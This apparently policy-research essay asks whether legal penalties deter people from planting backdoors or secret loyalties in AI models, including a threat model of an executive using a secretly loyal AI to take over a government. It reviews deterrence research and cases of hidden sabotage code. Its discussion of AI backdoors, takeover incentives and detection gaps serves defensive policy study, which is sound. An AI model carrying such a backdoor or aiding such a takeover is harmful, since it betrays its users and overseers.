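A thief can still go to prison after a successful theft, but someone who uses secretly loyal AI to take over a government faces the penalty only if the takeover fails.

Let q be the chance that the takeover succeeds, V the value of power to the person attempting it, and r the chance of punishment after a failure. A risk-neutral plotter goes ahead if:

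q × V > (1 − q) × r × S

Suppose r, the chance of being caught if the attempt fails, is 90%, because a failed coup is hard to hide. If the plan has a 10% chance of success, power must be worth more than 8.1 times the penalty to justify the attempt. At a 50% chance, power must be worth more than only 0.9 times the penalty, and at 90%, more than a tenth of it. Deterrence is therefore weakest when the plan is most likely to work. Raising the penalty can't change this much, since plotters in many countries already face life imprisonment or death.

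AI could make such plans more likely to succeed. Forethought points out that even dictators currently need the cooperation of soldiers and civil servants. Those people can refuse orders, warn others or testify, and the law can threaten each of them separately. If AI systems did their work, there would be far fewer people for the threat of prison to deter. The plan also wouldn't need the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could stop other forces from intervening.

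Legal penalties are most likely to work before anyone attempts to take power, while the courts are still independent. At this stage, an executive who has ordered a secret loyalty in an AI system but not yet used it can be prosecuted like anybody else. Detection matters far more than the length of the sentence for this offender, because removing the loyalty lowers the chance of taking power even if the case never reaches court.

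Technical limits can help for the same reason. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to taking power, but argues that some, including government oversight and software-enforced terms of service, would be hard for one person to remove. It also suggests that leaders may consider a takeover only when they see a clear opportunity. If so, keeping q low could prevent some attempts that no sentence would deter.

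A severe penalty can even push this kind of offender towards a coup. An executive who has already built a secret loyalty into a widely used model might think there is a 50% chance of eventually going to prison for it. If a takeover has a 60% chance of success and failure leads to punishment 90% of the time, attempting it reduces the risk of prison to 36%. The longer the sentence, the more the executive gains by reducing that risk. A much lighter penalty for those who confess and help remove the loyalty before using it would give the executive an alternative to attempting a takeover.

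## What do studies of other offences show about severity and certainty?

Most studies of other offences find that people commit less crime when they are more likely to be caught, but respond little when a long sentence gets longer. There is less evidence on educated people who plan their offences, but it suggests a few months in prison can deter them. It doesn't show that twenty years would deter them more than ten.

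### What the reviews conclude

In *Deterrence* (2017), a chapter that updates his 2013 review, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes that the certainty of getting caught deters crime far better than the severity of the punishment. In *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), a review of the economic research, Chalfin and McCrary find considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to the availability of attractive legitimate work, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of punishment.

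Later reviews mostly agree. According to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Impact of Long Sentences on Public Safety* (2024), longer sentences have at best a modest general deterrent effect on violent crime. They may even increase drug trafficking, because new recruits quickly replace the dealers who go to prison. A foreign intelligence service could replace a convicted officer in much the same way.

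*Is Deterrence Effective?* (Dolling, Entorf and colleagues, 2009) examined 700 studies and found that the research method influences the result, so averaging all the studies would not settle the matter. Nagin instead relies on five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing, and three of these found no effect. Young people in Florida face much harsher punishment once they turn 18, but their arrests did not noticeably fall at that age. In a national survey, young American men thought their risk of jail for car theft rose by about 5 percentage points when they came of age, yet there was no convincing sign that they committed less crime. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect either.

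The other two studies did find an effect. In one, a randomised trial, people who owed court fines were much more likely to pay when they faced imminent jail time, even a short stay. The other, on California's three-strikes law, found that a very long sentence had a moderate effect. Nagin infers that the first months of a sentence deter much more than extra years added to a long one.

The evidence that certainty deters crime comes mainly from studies of policing. In one experiment, police doubled their patrols in high-crime places, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. Nagin thinks patrols work mostly because visible officers discourage people from offending. He found little evidence that better detective work after a crime makes an arrest more likely.

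Evidence about police patrols is harder to apply to backdoors, because nobody patrols the weights of a model. When the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the country's entire police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply, but fraud, which is more like a backdoor, was less affected. The nearest equivalent to a patrol might be a rule that a second engineer must approve every change to a training run. An audit a year later is closer to detective work, and the evidence that detective work deters crime is much weaker.

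Nagin also points out that the research is almost entirely about the risk of getting caught, with little on the later risks of conviction and prison. People can lose their jobs and their friends' respect through arrest alone. The evidence therefore supports efforts to discover backdoors and trace who planted them, but it doesn't show that mandatory prison sentences for those convicted would add to deterrence.

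### A pardon in Italy and three strikes in California

If a country doubles its sentences and crime falls, the reason may be incapacitation rather than deterrence. To separate the two, researchers look for people who are all free but would face different sentences for the same new crime.

Italy created such a group in 2006, when its parliament took three years off most prisoners' sentences to relieve overcrowding. Almost 22,000 people left prison on 1 August. Anyone who committed a new crime within five years and received more than two years for it would also have to serve the time the pardon had suspended. A burglar who had served two years of a three-year sentence therefore risked one extra year in prison, while a burglar who had served one year of the same sentence risked two. The difference depended only on when each had entered prison, which was more or less random.

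Drago, Galbiati and Vertova (2009), in *The Deterrent Effects of Prison*, followed 20,950 of these people for seven months, during which 11.5% went back to prison. Each extra month of suspended sentence lowered the chance of return by 0.16 percentage points. They estimated that a 10% longer expected sentence reduced reoffending by 7.4% over the seven months (an elasticity of −0.74) and by about 4.5% over a full year (−0.45). People whose original sentences were relatively long did not seem to respond.

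Everyone in the study was free, so incapacitation can't explain this result. But the burglar with the longer suspended sentence had also spent a year less in an overcrowded prison, and he may have reoffended less because prison had done him less harm. Drago and colleagues could not separate this effect from deterrence. In *Deterrence Is De Minimis*, a review for the funder Open Philanthropy, Roodman (2017) judges deterrence the likelier explanation. But he notes that the people in the study had received a dramatic personal warning, while most people are only vaguely aware of a change in sentencing law. A longer sentence for planting backdoors won't deter an engineer who doesn't know about it.

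California's three-strikes law of 1994 is a better test of very long sentences. A person with two convictions for serious or violent felonies faced 25 years to life for a third felony, even a minor one. *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2007) compared people who had two strikes with people who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of a lesser offence. The two-strike group had lower arrest rates, by about 20% according to Nagin and 15% a year according to Roodman, who converts his figure to an elasticity of −0.12.

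Roodman obtained the data and found reasons to doubt even this modest effect. The two-strike group averaged 7.57 earlier arrests, compared with 8.53 in the other group, so they may simply have been less active criminals. The difference in later arrests was also largely confined to drug crimes, with essentially no effect on the main violent and property crimes.

If the two elasticities held for large changes, doubling the sentence would cut offending by about 40% on the Italian figure and 8% on the Californian one. The Californian figure seems a better guide to doubling a ten-year sentence for backdoors, since it comes from a threat of decades in prison.

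An earlier Californian study, *Using Sentence Enhancements to Distinguish between Deterrence and Incapacitation* (Kessler and Levitt, 1998), found a much larger effect. It examined Proposition 8, a 1982 law that added time to sentences for certain crimes. Most of these offenders would have gone to prison anyway, so the extra time would begin only after their ordinary sentences ended. An immediate drop in crime should therefore be due to deterrence. Within a year, the crimes covered by the law had fallen by more than 10% relative to similar crimes, and within three years by 20% to 40%. However, the criminologists Webster, Doob and Zimring later argued that these crimes were already falling before the law passed.

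The three-strikes law may also have encouraged worse crimes. Iyengar (2008), in *I'd rather be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb*, estimated that the law made people facing a third strike 28% less likely to commit crimes, but made the crimes they did commit more likely to be violent. Equal sentences for all backdoors could weaken marginal deterrence in the same way, but this study is weak evidence. Its method relies on a burglary followed by a theft counting as two strikes and the reverse order counting as one, but Roodman says both orders counted as one.

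### Speed, publicity and experience

There is little evidence for the common belief that punishment deters better when it comes quickly. Tyler (2024), who reviewed the research for a US government audience, ranks speed behind certainty but ahead of severity. *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment* (Dušek and Traxler, 2024), one of the few direct tests, used data from speed cameras near Prague that recorded every passing car. Early backlogs delayed some tickets by up to three months, and the researchers later arranged for the office to process tickets in random order. Receiving a ticket made drivers 34% to 44% less likely to speed, with no clear difference between tickets that arrived within days and those that took months. A backdoor might go unnoticed for years, and the study did not test delays that long.

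People's beliefs about the risk of getting caught can also change. In 1967 Britain made it a crime to drive with more than 0.08% alcohol in the blood. Deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights fell noticeably, then began to return to their old level. H. Laurence Ross, whose work Roodman describes, suggested that publicity had at first made drivers overestimate the risk. In 1970 police gave only one breath test for every two million miles driven, and drivers gradually realised how low the risk was. A new law on backdoors might deter people for a year or two and then lose its effect if nobody was prosecuted.

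Laboratory experiments can show how people learn about such risks. The American Technion Society's *On Violations, Enforcement, and Deterrence* (2021) describes a series of experiments led by Kinneret Teodorescu of the Technion, a university in Israel. Participants had many chances to earn extra money by reporting a false result. At first nobody checked their answers. Later the researchers checked a random sample and fined people for each lie they found. One group faced frequent checks with small fines, and another faced rare checks with large fines. The fines were set so that a lie cost the same on average in both groups.

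Four experiments with 816 participants found that frequent small fines reduced lying more than rare large ones. The difference was greatest among people who had lied most when nobody was checking. It was larger when checks were rarer and disappeared when they were moderately common. The researchers attribute the effect to people relying on the few past occasions they can remember. If one lie in twenty leads to a fine, someone who has lied ten times has a 60% chance of never having been fined. If one in two does, that chance is 0.1%.

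Zeng, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation in human punishment sensitivity*, found a similar pattern with 267 people from 24 countries. Players earned points by clicking on two planets, one of which sometimes attracted pirates. They were better at learning to avoid that planet when each click carried a 40% chance of losing 10% of their points than when it carried a 10% chance of losing 40%. Some kept clicking on it even after the researchers had explained how they were losing points.

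The players in these games made the same choice repeatedly, and none of them risked going to prison or losing a career. When people face a single choice and read the odds beforehand, they often give too much weight to a rare disaster. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* cites a study in which 83% of participants preferred a certain loss of 5 to a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000. An engineer who knows the penalty and is considering a single backdoor faces a choice more like the one in that study, so a severe but unlikely sentence may deter better than the games suggest. Someone who uploads dozens of altered models is more like the players, and will grow more confident each time nobody notices.

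### Fraud, tax evasion and corporate crime

Fraud and corporate crime are closer to planting a backdoor than robbery is, because they take planning and the offenders often have good jobs. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 58 studies of ways to deter corporate crime. Among measures used alone, only regulatory policy, which includes inspections, significantly deterred companies, though the results varied between types of study. New laws and punitive sanctions had no significant effect on their own. This may be partly because there are few good studies of them, so the review doesn't prove that punishment fails.

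Some of the best evidence for inspections comes from workplace safety. California randomly selected workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection, and their injury claims fell by 9.4% compared with similar uninspected workplaces, according to ISHN's *Workplace safety inspections save lives, don't destroy jobs*. However, an unsafe machine is much easier to see than a backdoor, and many of these employers were probably careless rather than deceptive.

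Tax evasion, like planting a backdoor, involves deliberate deception. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven et al., 2011) describes an experiment with about 40,000 Danish taxpayers. People hid almost none of the income that employers and banks had already reported to the tax authority, but much more of the income that only the taxpayers could report. The risk of detection probably explains the difference, since the authority could easily check income reported by employers and banks. For backdoors, this supports keeping tamper-proof records of training data.

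Richer taxpayers may react differently to the threat of an audit. In a Minnesota experiment published in 2001, Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian sent some people a letter saying that their tax returns would be closely examined. People on low and middle incomes then reported more income, but those on high incomes reported less than similar people who had received no letter. The researchers suggested that wealthy people with professional advisers may treat a tax return as the opening bid in a negotiation. Executives with good lawyers might treat a compulsory audit of their AI models similarly.

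Studies of fraud can miss offences that nobody discovers. Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated the share that goes undetected in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023). When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to look hard for old frauds. The researchers compared how much fraud came to light at these companies and at others, and estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are normally detected. They also estimated that about 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

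Auditors examine listed companies' accounts every year, but no comparable system exists for AI models. The earlier guess that an employee's backdoor has a 30% chance of being discovered may therefore be too high.

### Do professionals care more about severity?

One argument for heavy penalties is that professionals have more to lose than street offenders and are more likely to think through the consequences. The best evidence for this comes from Finland, where courts assign cases to judges at random and some judges send far more people to prison than others. *Punishing Financial Crimes* (Huttunen, Kaila and colleagues, 2026) used these differences to compare similar defendants who received different punishments.

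The American Economic Association's *The effect of prison sentences on financial crime* (2026) covers 44,611 people charged with financial crimes. A prison sentence reduced the chance of a new charge within three years by 43 percentage points. Incapacitation probably doesn't explain the reduction, because the people affected served only 142 days on average and the difference appeared only after two years. In fraud cases, prison also reduced the chance of colleagues committing financial crimes by 27 percentage points. The effect on colleagues is especially relevant to AI companies, where a conviction could deter a whole team.

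These effects are extremely large, considering that a little under half of financial-crime defendants reoffend within five years. They apply only to borderline cases in which judges might disagree about prison, and Finnish prisons put unusual emphasis on rehabilitation. The most important limitation is that the study compared prison with lighter punishments, not short sentences with long ones. It therefore supports making prison a real possibility for people who plant backdoors, but it does not show whether the maximum should be ten years or twenty.

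Short sentences can also have large effects on people who are not professionals. Jansson, Petterson-Lidbom and colleagues (2025) found in *Sentence Length and Recidivism* that a month in prison reduced reoffending among Swedish drunk drivers by about 80% over five years. The Finnish result may therefore show that a first prison stay strongly affects many kinds of people, rather than that professionals are especially sensitive to severity.

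Professionals do have more to lose, but much of that loss, such as an engineer's career, comes from exposure rather than from a longer sentence. This suggests that professionals are especially sensitive to the certainty of being caught. America's Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 raised the maximum sentence for mail and wire fraud from five years to twenty, but it also changed how companies are audited, so it is hard to tell what effect the longer sentences had.

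Even a high risk of getting caught may not stop people if the reward is large enough. *Good News and Bad News About Incentives to Violate the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act* reports a survey of 523 people, described as the next generation of employees, about illegally obtaining and releasing private health records. Depending on the scenario, 35% to 46% named a price at which they would do it, although more than half of all participants put the chance of getting caught above 75%. In a smaller pilot with medical residents and executive MBA candidates, only 6% named a price. In the main group, 25% to 30% said they could be persuaded for more than $100,000, an amount a foreign intelligence service could easily pay an engineer to plant a backdoor. However, answers about imaginary bribes are weak evidence of what people would really do.

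## When computer crime was punished, did it stop or move?

Computer attacks usually fell for a few weeks after police acted against the people or websites behind them, then rose again. In the meantime, some attacks moved to other countries or services. A treaty that helps police forces work together may have had a longer effect. None of the main studies measured what happens when a country lengthens its sentences for hacking, but two compared sentences with other measures, and in those two, sentences had no consistent effect.

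Most of this evidence is about denial-of-service attacks, in which someone floods a website or a home internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Researchers can count these attacks, so they can see whether offenders stopped and where they went.

### Attacks from abroad rose after American enforcement

Png, Wang and Wang (2008), in *The Deterrent and Displacement Effects of Information Security Enforcement*, collected 192 news reports of authorities investigating, arresting, prosecuting or convicting hackers. The reports came from 15 countries between January 2004 and June 2006, 73 of them from the United States. The researchers compared the number of attacks from a country in the 15 days around each report, from a week before to a week after, with the number at other times. The attack counts came from security systems covering more than 500,000 internet addresses.

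Enforcement had little measurable effect on attacks from the same country. In the main estimate, a report of enforcement was associated with 1.4% fewer of these attacks (a coefficient of −0.013 on a logarithmic scale), but the standard error was 4.75 percentage points, so the true effect could easily be zero. American enforcement was associated with 14% more attacks from the other 14 countries (a coefficient of 0.132), with a standard error of only 2.4 points.

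The main flaw is that the data show where an attack appeared to come from, which may not be where the attacker was. Hackers often work through bots, other people's computers that they have infected and control remotely. Someone in Ohio who read about a conviction might have switched from bots in Texas to bots in Poland. Png and colleagues think this happened, because the increase was about the same in every country. If so, American enforcement made attackers switch to bots in other countries, and we can't tell whether it made any of them stop.

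There are also reasons to doubt the 14% figure. When the researchers counted only the days after each report, the increase was 7% over one week and 4.5% over two, and the two-week figure was not statistically clear. They suggest that word of the cases got out before the press reported them. But a worldwide wave of attacks could have coincided with some of the American cases. The method can't rule this out, because an American case falls on the same day for all 14 countries. The 73 windows of 15 days for American cases also add up to more days than the whole study period, so many must have overlapped, leaving fairly few ordinary days for comparison.

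Attacks from abroad rose by 21% after American reports that mentioned no fine or prison, by 8% after prison sentences and by almost nothing after fines. If fear of a severe sentence drove hackers to use foreign computers, prison sentences should have had the largest effect. Six of the 11 American reports with no penalty were about investigations or prosecutions rather than convictions, so some hackers may have reacted to the risk of getting caught rather than to a sentence. Png and colleagues are more cautious and attribute the odd result to the small number of such cases.

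The researchers also predicted how many attacks each country would have produced without enforcement. With this second method, they found a 12% drop in attacks around enforcement reports in the United States, Britain, Italy and Sweden, and no clear pattern in five other countries. They trust this method less because the enforcement cases came so close together, but the result leaves open the possibility that enforcement deterred some attackers at home for a week or two.

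### A treaty that made hackers easier to trace

If attackers respond to enforcement by working through other countries, cooperation between countries should help. The Budapest Convention requires its members to help each other investigate hacking. Since it lets each member decide how long sentences should be, any effect it has probably comes more from a higher chance of getting caught than from harsher penalties.

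An early study, Wang and Kim's *Cyber Attacks* (2009), tracked attacks originating from 62 countries from 2003 to 2007. Signing the Convention was associated with about 16% to 25% fewer attacks from a country. This is hard to interpret because a signature alone changes no law. Ratifying the Convention and bringing it into force should matter more, but neither had a significant effect. Many countries had also signed in 2001, before the data begin, so the estimate depends on countries that signed later, which may have been improving their computer security at the same time.

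*Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation* (Hui, Kim and Wang, 2017) used records of denial-of-service attacks on victims in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. It controlled for each country's trend and domestic cybercrime laws. Twenty-three of the countries enforced the Convention on Cybercrime, 12 of them with reservations (opt-outs from some provisions). According to a summary from HKUST, the Hong Kong university where Hui works, enforcement reduced attacks by 11.8% on average. The reduction was 68.7% in countries that enforced the whole treaty, and there was none in countries with reservations.

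Countries that made a reservation against preserving stored computer data for foreign police had more attacks. Such data can show who was using a particular internet address at a particular time, and internet companies often delete it quickly. The difference in attacks suggests that attackers cared whether police could trace them across a border.

The effect took time to appear. In Hui and colleagues' yearly estimates, countries enforcing the treaty had about 28% more victims than expected in 2004, when few countries enforced it, and no clear difference in 2005. From 2006 to 2008, they had 22% to 34% fewer than expected. The police may have needed a few years to learn to use the treaty, or the countries that joined later may have differed from the earlier ones.

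Some attacks moved to countries that didn't enforce the Convention. Among these countries, those whose networks had more connections to enforcing countries had more victims. So the 11.8% isn't a worldwide reduction. Suppose two countries have 100 victims each, one joins the Convention, and six attacks move from it to the other. The member then has 94 victims, 11% fewer than the non-member's 106, but the total hasn't changed.

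Hui and colleagues also collected posts from a hacker forum, which show how some users thought about the law. When one user asked about the risks of attacking a gaming server, another replied that Britain now had heavy sentences for this. The advice that followed was to "do it from a public wifi and you should be ok". A different user recommended connecting through a company in another country, because it wouldn't have to give the police any records. The researchers chose these posts to illustrate their argument, so they don't show how common such thinking was, but they are examples of people who knew about a penalty and responded by looking for ways to avoid detection.

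### Fewer victims or stronger attacks?

An earlier working paper by the same three researchers, however, found that enforcing the Convention made attacks 43% to 52% more intense. *Marginal deterrence in the enforcement of law* (Hui, Kim and Wang, 2013) covered 240 countries over five years, and found that enforcement did not significantly reduce the chance that a country would be attacked at all. The researchers blamed a failure of marginal deterrence, since small attacks now carried a risk of prison too, which left attackers with less reason to avoid larger ones.

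Whether the two results conflict depends on what "intense" means. If it means the force of each attack, both can be true, because attackers could hit fewer computers but each one harder. The Convention would then have reduced the number of offences while making the remaining ones worse. A backdoor law with the same effect would stop most pranks but lead the remaining offenders to attempt something more ambitious.

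If intensity means the number of victims in a country under attack, the results contradict each other. A country that is attacked as often as before, with 50% more victims per attack, has more victims in total, but the 2017 paper found fewer. Differences in the countries covered or in the statistical methods might explain such a contradiction.

The 2017 result seems a more reliable guide to the number of victims. It holds, with a reduction of about 13%, when the comparison includes only Council of Europe members, which are more alike than the full sample. The finding about reservations also fits a plausible mechanism. The 2013 paper is at best suggestive evidence that punishment makes offences worse. Its result, like that of the three-strikes study that pointed in the same direction, depends heavily on details of the method.

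### Arrests, sentences, seizures and warnings

Most people who launch denial-of-service attacks don't know how to do it themselves. They pay $10 or $20 a month to a website called a booter, usually to knock an opponent out of an online game. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured what happened to these attacks after different kinds of police and court action. Its data came from decoy computers that look like the vulnerable machines booters exploit, but record each attempted attack without passing it on.

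The researchers modelled the number of attacks per week from June 2016 to April 2019, looked for periods when it fell clearly below the trend, and checked what had happened at the time. They found five such drops, each around the time of a police or court action. The table gives their estimates by where the victims were, which is a fair guide to where the attackers were because games usually match players with others in the same country.

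| Event | Worldwide | Duration | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks | −48% | −30% |
| British court sentences a man over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks | −20% | no clear change |
| Police seize the booter Webstresser and arrest its alleged operators, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks | no clear change | −24% |
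| American court sentences a creator of the attack software Mirai, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks | −27% | −31% |
| FBI seizes 15 booter web addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks | −27% | −49% |

The researchers started from the drops and then looked for causes, so some of the matches could be coincidences. This matters most for the court cases, since there were several and only some coincided with a drop.

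The two sentences in the table may not have deterred attacks, even though attacks fell in both countries afterwards. After the British sentence, attacks fell by 20% in Britain, but they fell further in France (30%) and Russia (37%), where people had less reason to fear a British court. Britain's National Crime Agency also began a campaign of warning advertisements in the same month. After the American sentence, attacks fell by 31% in the United States, but other events may have disrupted the market around that time. Collier and colleagues conclude that reports of sentences had no consistent effect.

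A later paper by the same team, *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2021), analysed a slightly shorter period and reported that attacks dropped after these sentences in Poland, France and Russia, rather than in the countries where the trials took place. This contradicts the earlier figures for Britain and the United States. The team suspects that the drops happened because large booters closed temporarily for other reasons. Whether or not that is right, there is no convincing evidence that a sentence reduced attacks inside the country that imposed it.

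Harsher sentences didn't work better. The vDOS defendant received a suspended sentence, and the Mirai defendant got six months of home confinement, community service and an order to pay $8.6 million. The British teenager who sold his attack program was sentenced to 21 months in prison in April 2017, and an American booter operator got three months in March 2018, but attacks didn't drop significantly after either sentencing. Collier and colleagues found no link between the length of a sentence and its effect, though with so few cases they could have detected only a strong link.

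One reason may be that hardly anyone in the booter business paid attention to sentences. The researchers searched 1.8 million messages from 236 chat channels used by booter operators and customers. They found plenty of talk about the police but none about sentencing. In interviews, operators said that people who got caught had made mistakes they themselves would avoid.

Arrests did little better, as 38 of the 45 the team identified belonged to campaigns with no significant effect on attacks. Operators outside the United States and Europe felt fairly safe. Small operators everywhere thought the police had more important things to do, and few of them ever heard from the police.

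The longest drop in the table lasted 13 weeks and didn't follow a punishment. An FBI agent telephoned the owner of the forum, who then closed the section where booters advertised and customers compared them. The warning advertisements didn't punish anyone either. From late December 2017 to June 2018, young people in Britain who searched Google for booters saw a notice that booter attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets had grown throughout 2017 but stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. Growth in Britain resumed a few months after the advertisements ended. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, and it probably worked because many customers believed that using a booter was legal. Similar advertisements in other European countries had mixed results.

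Seizing booter websites reduced attacks more reliably than sentences did, but it also moved some customers elsewhere. After the FBI seizures of December 2018, one surviving booter ended up with about 60% of the market. From March 2019, the booters' own published attack counts rose again, while the decoy counts stayed roughly level. The researchers think operators had switched to an attack method the decoys couldn't detect, in which case the decoy data alone would have made displacement look like deterrence.

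### Half the seized sites were soon back

Police tried a much larger operation four years later. In December 2022 they seized the web addresses of 48 booters, about half of those in operation, and in May 2023 they seized the addresses of 11 booters, nine of which they had also targeted in December. The National Crime Agency also set up fake booters that warned people who tried to register. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, measured the results using four separate sets of attack records and data on visits to the seized addresses. They had some of the visit data because they helped the police with the operation.

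The December seizures reduced attacks by 20% to 40% for about six weeks. This may overstate their effect, because attacks often fall around Christmas. In two of the four sets of records, attacks also fell significantly at Christmas 2021, when police had seized nothing. The May seizures had no significant effect on attacks in any of the records.

The difference seems to be that by May the less committed operators had left, and those who remained knew how to get back online. After the December seizures, 23 of the 48 booters never returned, and at least two operators gave up openly, one of them offering to sell his software. The other 25 booters came back under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters seized in May came back, half within two days. The typical time between registering a new address and getting the site running again fell from eight hours for the December group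 as a whole to one hour for the nine booters that police seized a second time.

The operators also started to move their business away from American companies, which had registered 88% of the addresses seized in December but only 69% of those seized in May. This is weak evidence because the later group had just 13 addresses, but it is what one would expect after American companies had helped the FBI.

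The operators lost customers because of the seizures. Their new sites attracted 80% to 90% fewer visitors than the old ones, even though the names were often almost identical. Vu and colleagues noticed that hackers on one popular forum had largely stopped claiming that booters were legal, and seemed more worried about arrest than five years earlier. Yet the number of attacks recovered, probably because customers found new booters or other ways to attack.

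Markets for illegal drugs on hidden websites followed a similar pattern. In November 2014, police in many countries shut down several of these markets in Operation Onymous. David Décary-Hétu and Luca Giommoni, whose study Collier and colleagues summarise, found fewer active dealers for about two months afterwards and a smaller drop in purchases, but no lasting effect on trade. Another study in the same summary, by Isak Ladegaard, found that revenue at these markets seemed to rise after highly publicised sentences. The best known was the life sentence an American court gave in 2015 to Ross Ulbricht, founder of the drug market Silk Road, and news of his trial may have advertised the markets.

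Displacement can help the police. After they closed the drug market AlphaBay in 2017, many of its customers moved to a rival, Hansa, without knowing that Dutch police were already monitoring it. This worked because customers needed another market and the police could guess which one they would choose.

### How a backdoor differs from a booter

Researchers could measure the effect of these police operations because there were tens of thousands of attacks a week. Nobody could do the same for AI backdoors. If investigators discovered ten planted backdoors a year and a new law reduced this to seven, researchers would need about seven years of data before the law and seven years after it to have even a 50% chance of detecting the change, because the number would also vary by chance from year to year. They would also have the same problem as with the decoys, since investigators would find fewer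 backdoors if offenders simply hid them better.

Booters are also easier for the police to find than people who plant backdoors. A booter has to advertise, take payments and answer customers' questions, and its victims notice at once that they are offline. Someone who plants a backdoor needs no customers and hopes the victims will never notice. If sentences had no consistent effect on people running public websites, they are even less likely to deter someone who expects never to be discovered.

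There is one good reason to expect penalties to deter AI engineers more than they deter people in the booter business. Many people in that business are teenagers or in their early twenties, with no career to lose, and some believed they were doing nothing illegal. An engineer at an AI company would know that secretly sabotaging a model is wrong and would lose a great deal if caught. The evidence from Finnish financial crime, where prison had a large effect, is therefore probably a better guide to how employees would respond than the evidence from booters. Warning advertisements would be wasted on employees, who already know that sabotage is wrong, but might work on people who post poisoned text as a joke or protest and haven't thought about whether it is a crime.

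People who publish altered open-weight models have the most in common with booter operators. Both depend on a public website and can return under a new name within hours. Removing the models could still be worthwhile, because a new account has no reputation and may attract far fewer downloads, just as the reopened booters attracted far fewer visitors. However, removal doesn't disable copies of a backdoored model that people have already downloaded, whereas seizing a booter stops its attacks immediately.

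Whether crime shifts between countries also depends on the offender. A hacker can switch to infected computers in Poland in minutes, and someone posting poisoned text can just as easily use a foreign server. Employees can't move their offence abroad, because the access they need comes with their job.

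## What happened to people and companies caught hiding code in their own products?

Most of the employees went to prison for six months to about five years, and the companies paid penalties that grew from millions of dollars to billions. Even so, one manufacturer that signed a record settlement in 1998 faced similar charges in 2024.

These cases resemble AI backdoors more closely than booter websites do. The offenders had permission to write the software, and most of the code they hid took effect only under conditions they had chosen. But there are only a few such cases, and all involve offenders who were caught.

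### A lottery with predictable days

Eddie Tipton, director of security at the Multi-State Lottery Association, wrote the software for the computers it supplied to American state lotteries to draw winning numbers. On most days the software picked numbers at random, but on a few dates each year hidden code produced numbers that Tipton could predict, and friends and relatives bought the tickets. Fox News reported that investigators had linked him to six jackpots. His brother won one of them in Colorado in 2005, and an FBI interview about that win did not uncover the scheme.

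The lotteries had safeguards. According to the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016), the association normally had outside experts check its software, but the file in Wisconsin's machines was not the one they had checked. Tipton's friend Robert Rhodes told investigators that an external auditor had watched online while Tipton prepared the altered software. Tipton was also present at some of Wisconsin's regular security audits. His code affected four of the roughly 300 Megabucks drawings between December 2007 and December 2010. Those four results looked as random as the others, so studying past drawings would hardly have exposed him.

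Tipton was caught because of a $16.5 million jackpot, which Iowa's lottery refused to pay in 2011 after the people claiming it told strange and changing stories. The authorities released a shop video of the ticket buyer in 2014, and Tipton's co-workers recognised him despite his disguise. *Iowa officials relieved as seven-year saga starting with suspicious Hot Lotto ends* (Boshart, 2017) reports that Tipton had been wiping computers as investigators closed in. They found the code about ten years after the Colorado win, and only because one machine in Wisconsin was out of his reach.

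The delay also helped him in court. Iowa charged him more than four years after the drawing, past the three-year time limit, and the state's supreme court ruled that the tampering charge should have been dismissed, according to Justia's *State v. Tipton* (2017). Tipton still pleaded guilty to a broader charge of ongoing criminal conduct and received a sentence of up to 25 years. He left prison on parole in 2022 after about five years. The courts had ordered him to repay $2.2 million, but CBS News' *Eddie Tipton, Iowa Man Convicted Of Lottery Rigging Scheme In Colorado* reported that by 2019 he had paid less than $2,000.

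An AI backdoor could easily lie dormant for longer than three years, or longer than the five-year limit for prosecuting most federal crimes in the United States. If it is discovered in year six, the person who planted it no longer faces a twenty-year sentence, unless the law counts the time from discovery.

Lotteries have since tightened their security and divided sensitive work among more people. If nobody has repeated the fraud, that may be due more to the new procedures than to Tipton's sentence.

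### Employees who sabotaged their employers

Davis Lu was a software developer at a company that The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025) identifies as Eaton, which makes power management equipment. A reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities. By early August 2019, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*, he had added code that crashed the company's servers, along with a logic bomb that would lock out every user if the company disabled his account. The logic bomb went off on 9 September, when the company put him on leave, and affected thousands of people around the world.

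Lu had named the logic bomb after himself, using an abbreviation of "Is Davis Lu enabled". A jury convicted him in March 2025. That August, almost six years after the damage, a judge sentenced him to four years in prison out of a possible ten. A higher maximum seems unlikely to have deterred someone who was angry enough to do this and so careless about being identified.

David Tinley, a contractor for Siemens in Pennsylvania, built spreadsheets for the company and hid logic bombs in them. These made the spreadsheets fail after certain dates, so that Siemens would call him in to fix them. The scheme lasted about two years. In 2016, Siemens urgently needed a spreadsheet while he was away, so he had to give staff the password, and they found the code. He received six months in prison in 2019.

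The case closest to AI development is also the least certain, because no court is known to have ruled on it. After rumours spread on Chinese social media, ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for interfering with AI model training (Fortune, 2024). It then sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. ByteDance alleges that he tampered with a research project's code in June and July because he was unhappy with how resources were allocated, but says its official projects were unaffected (TechNode, 2024).

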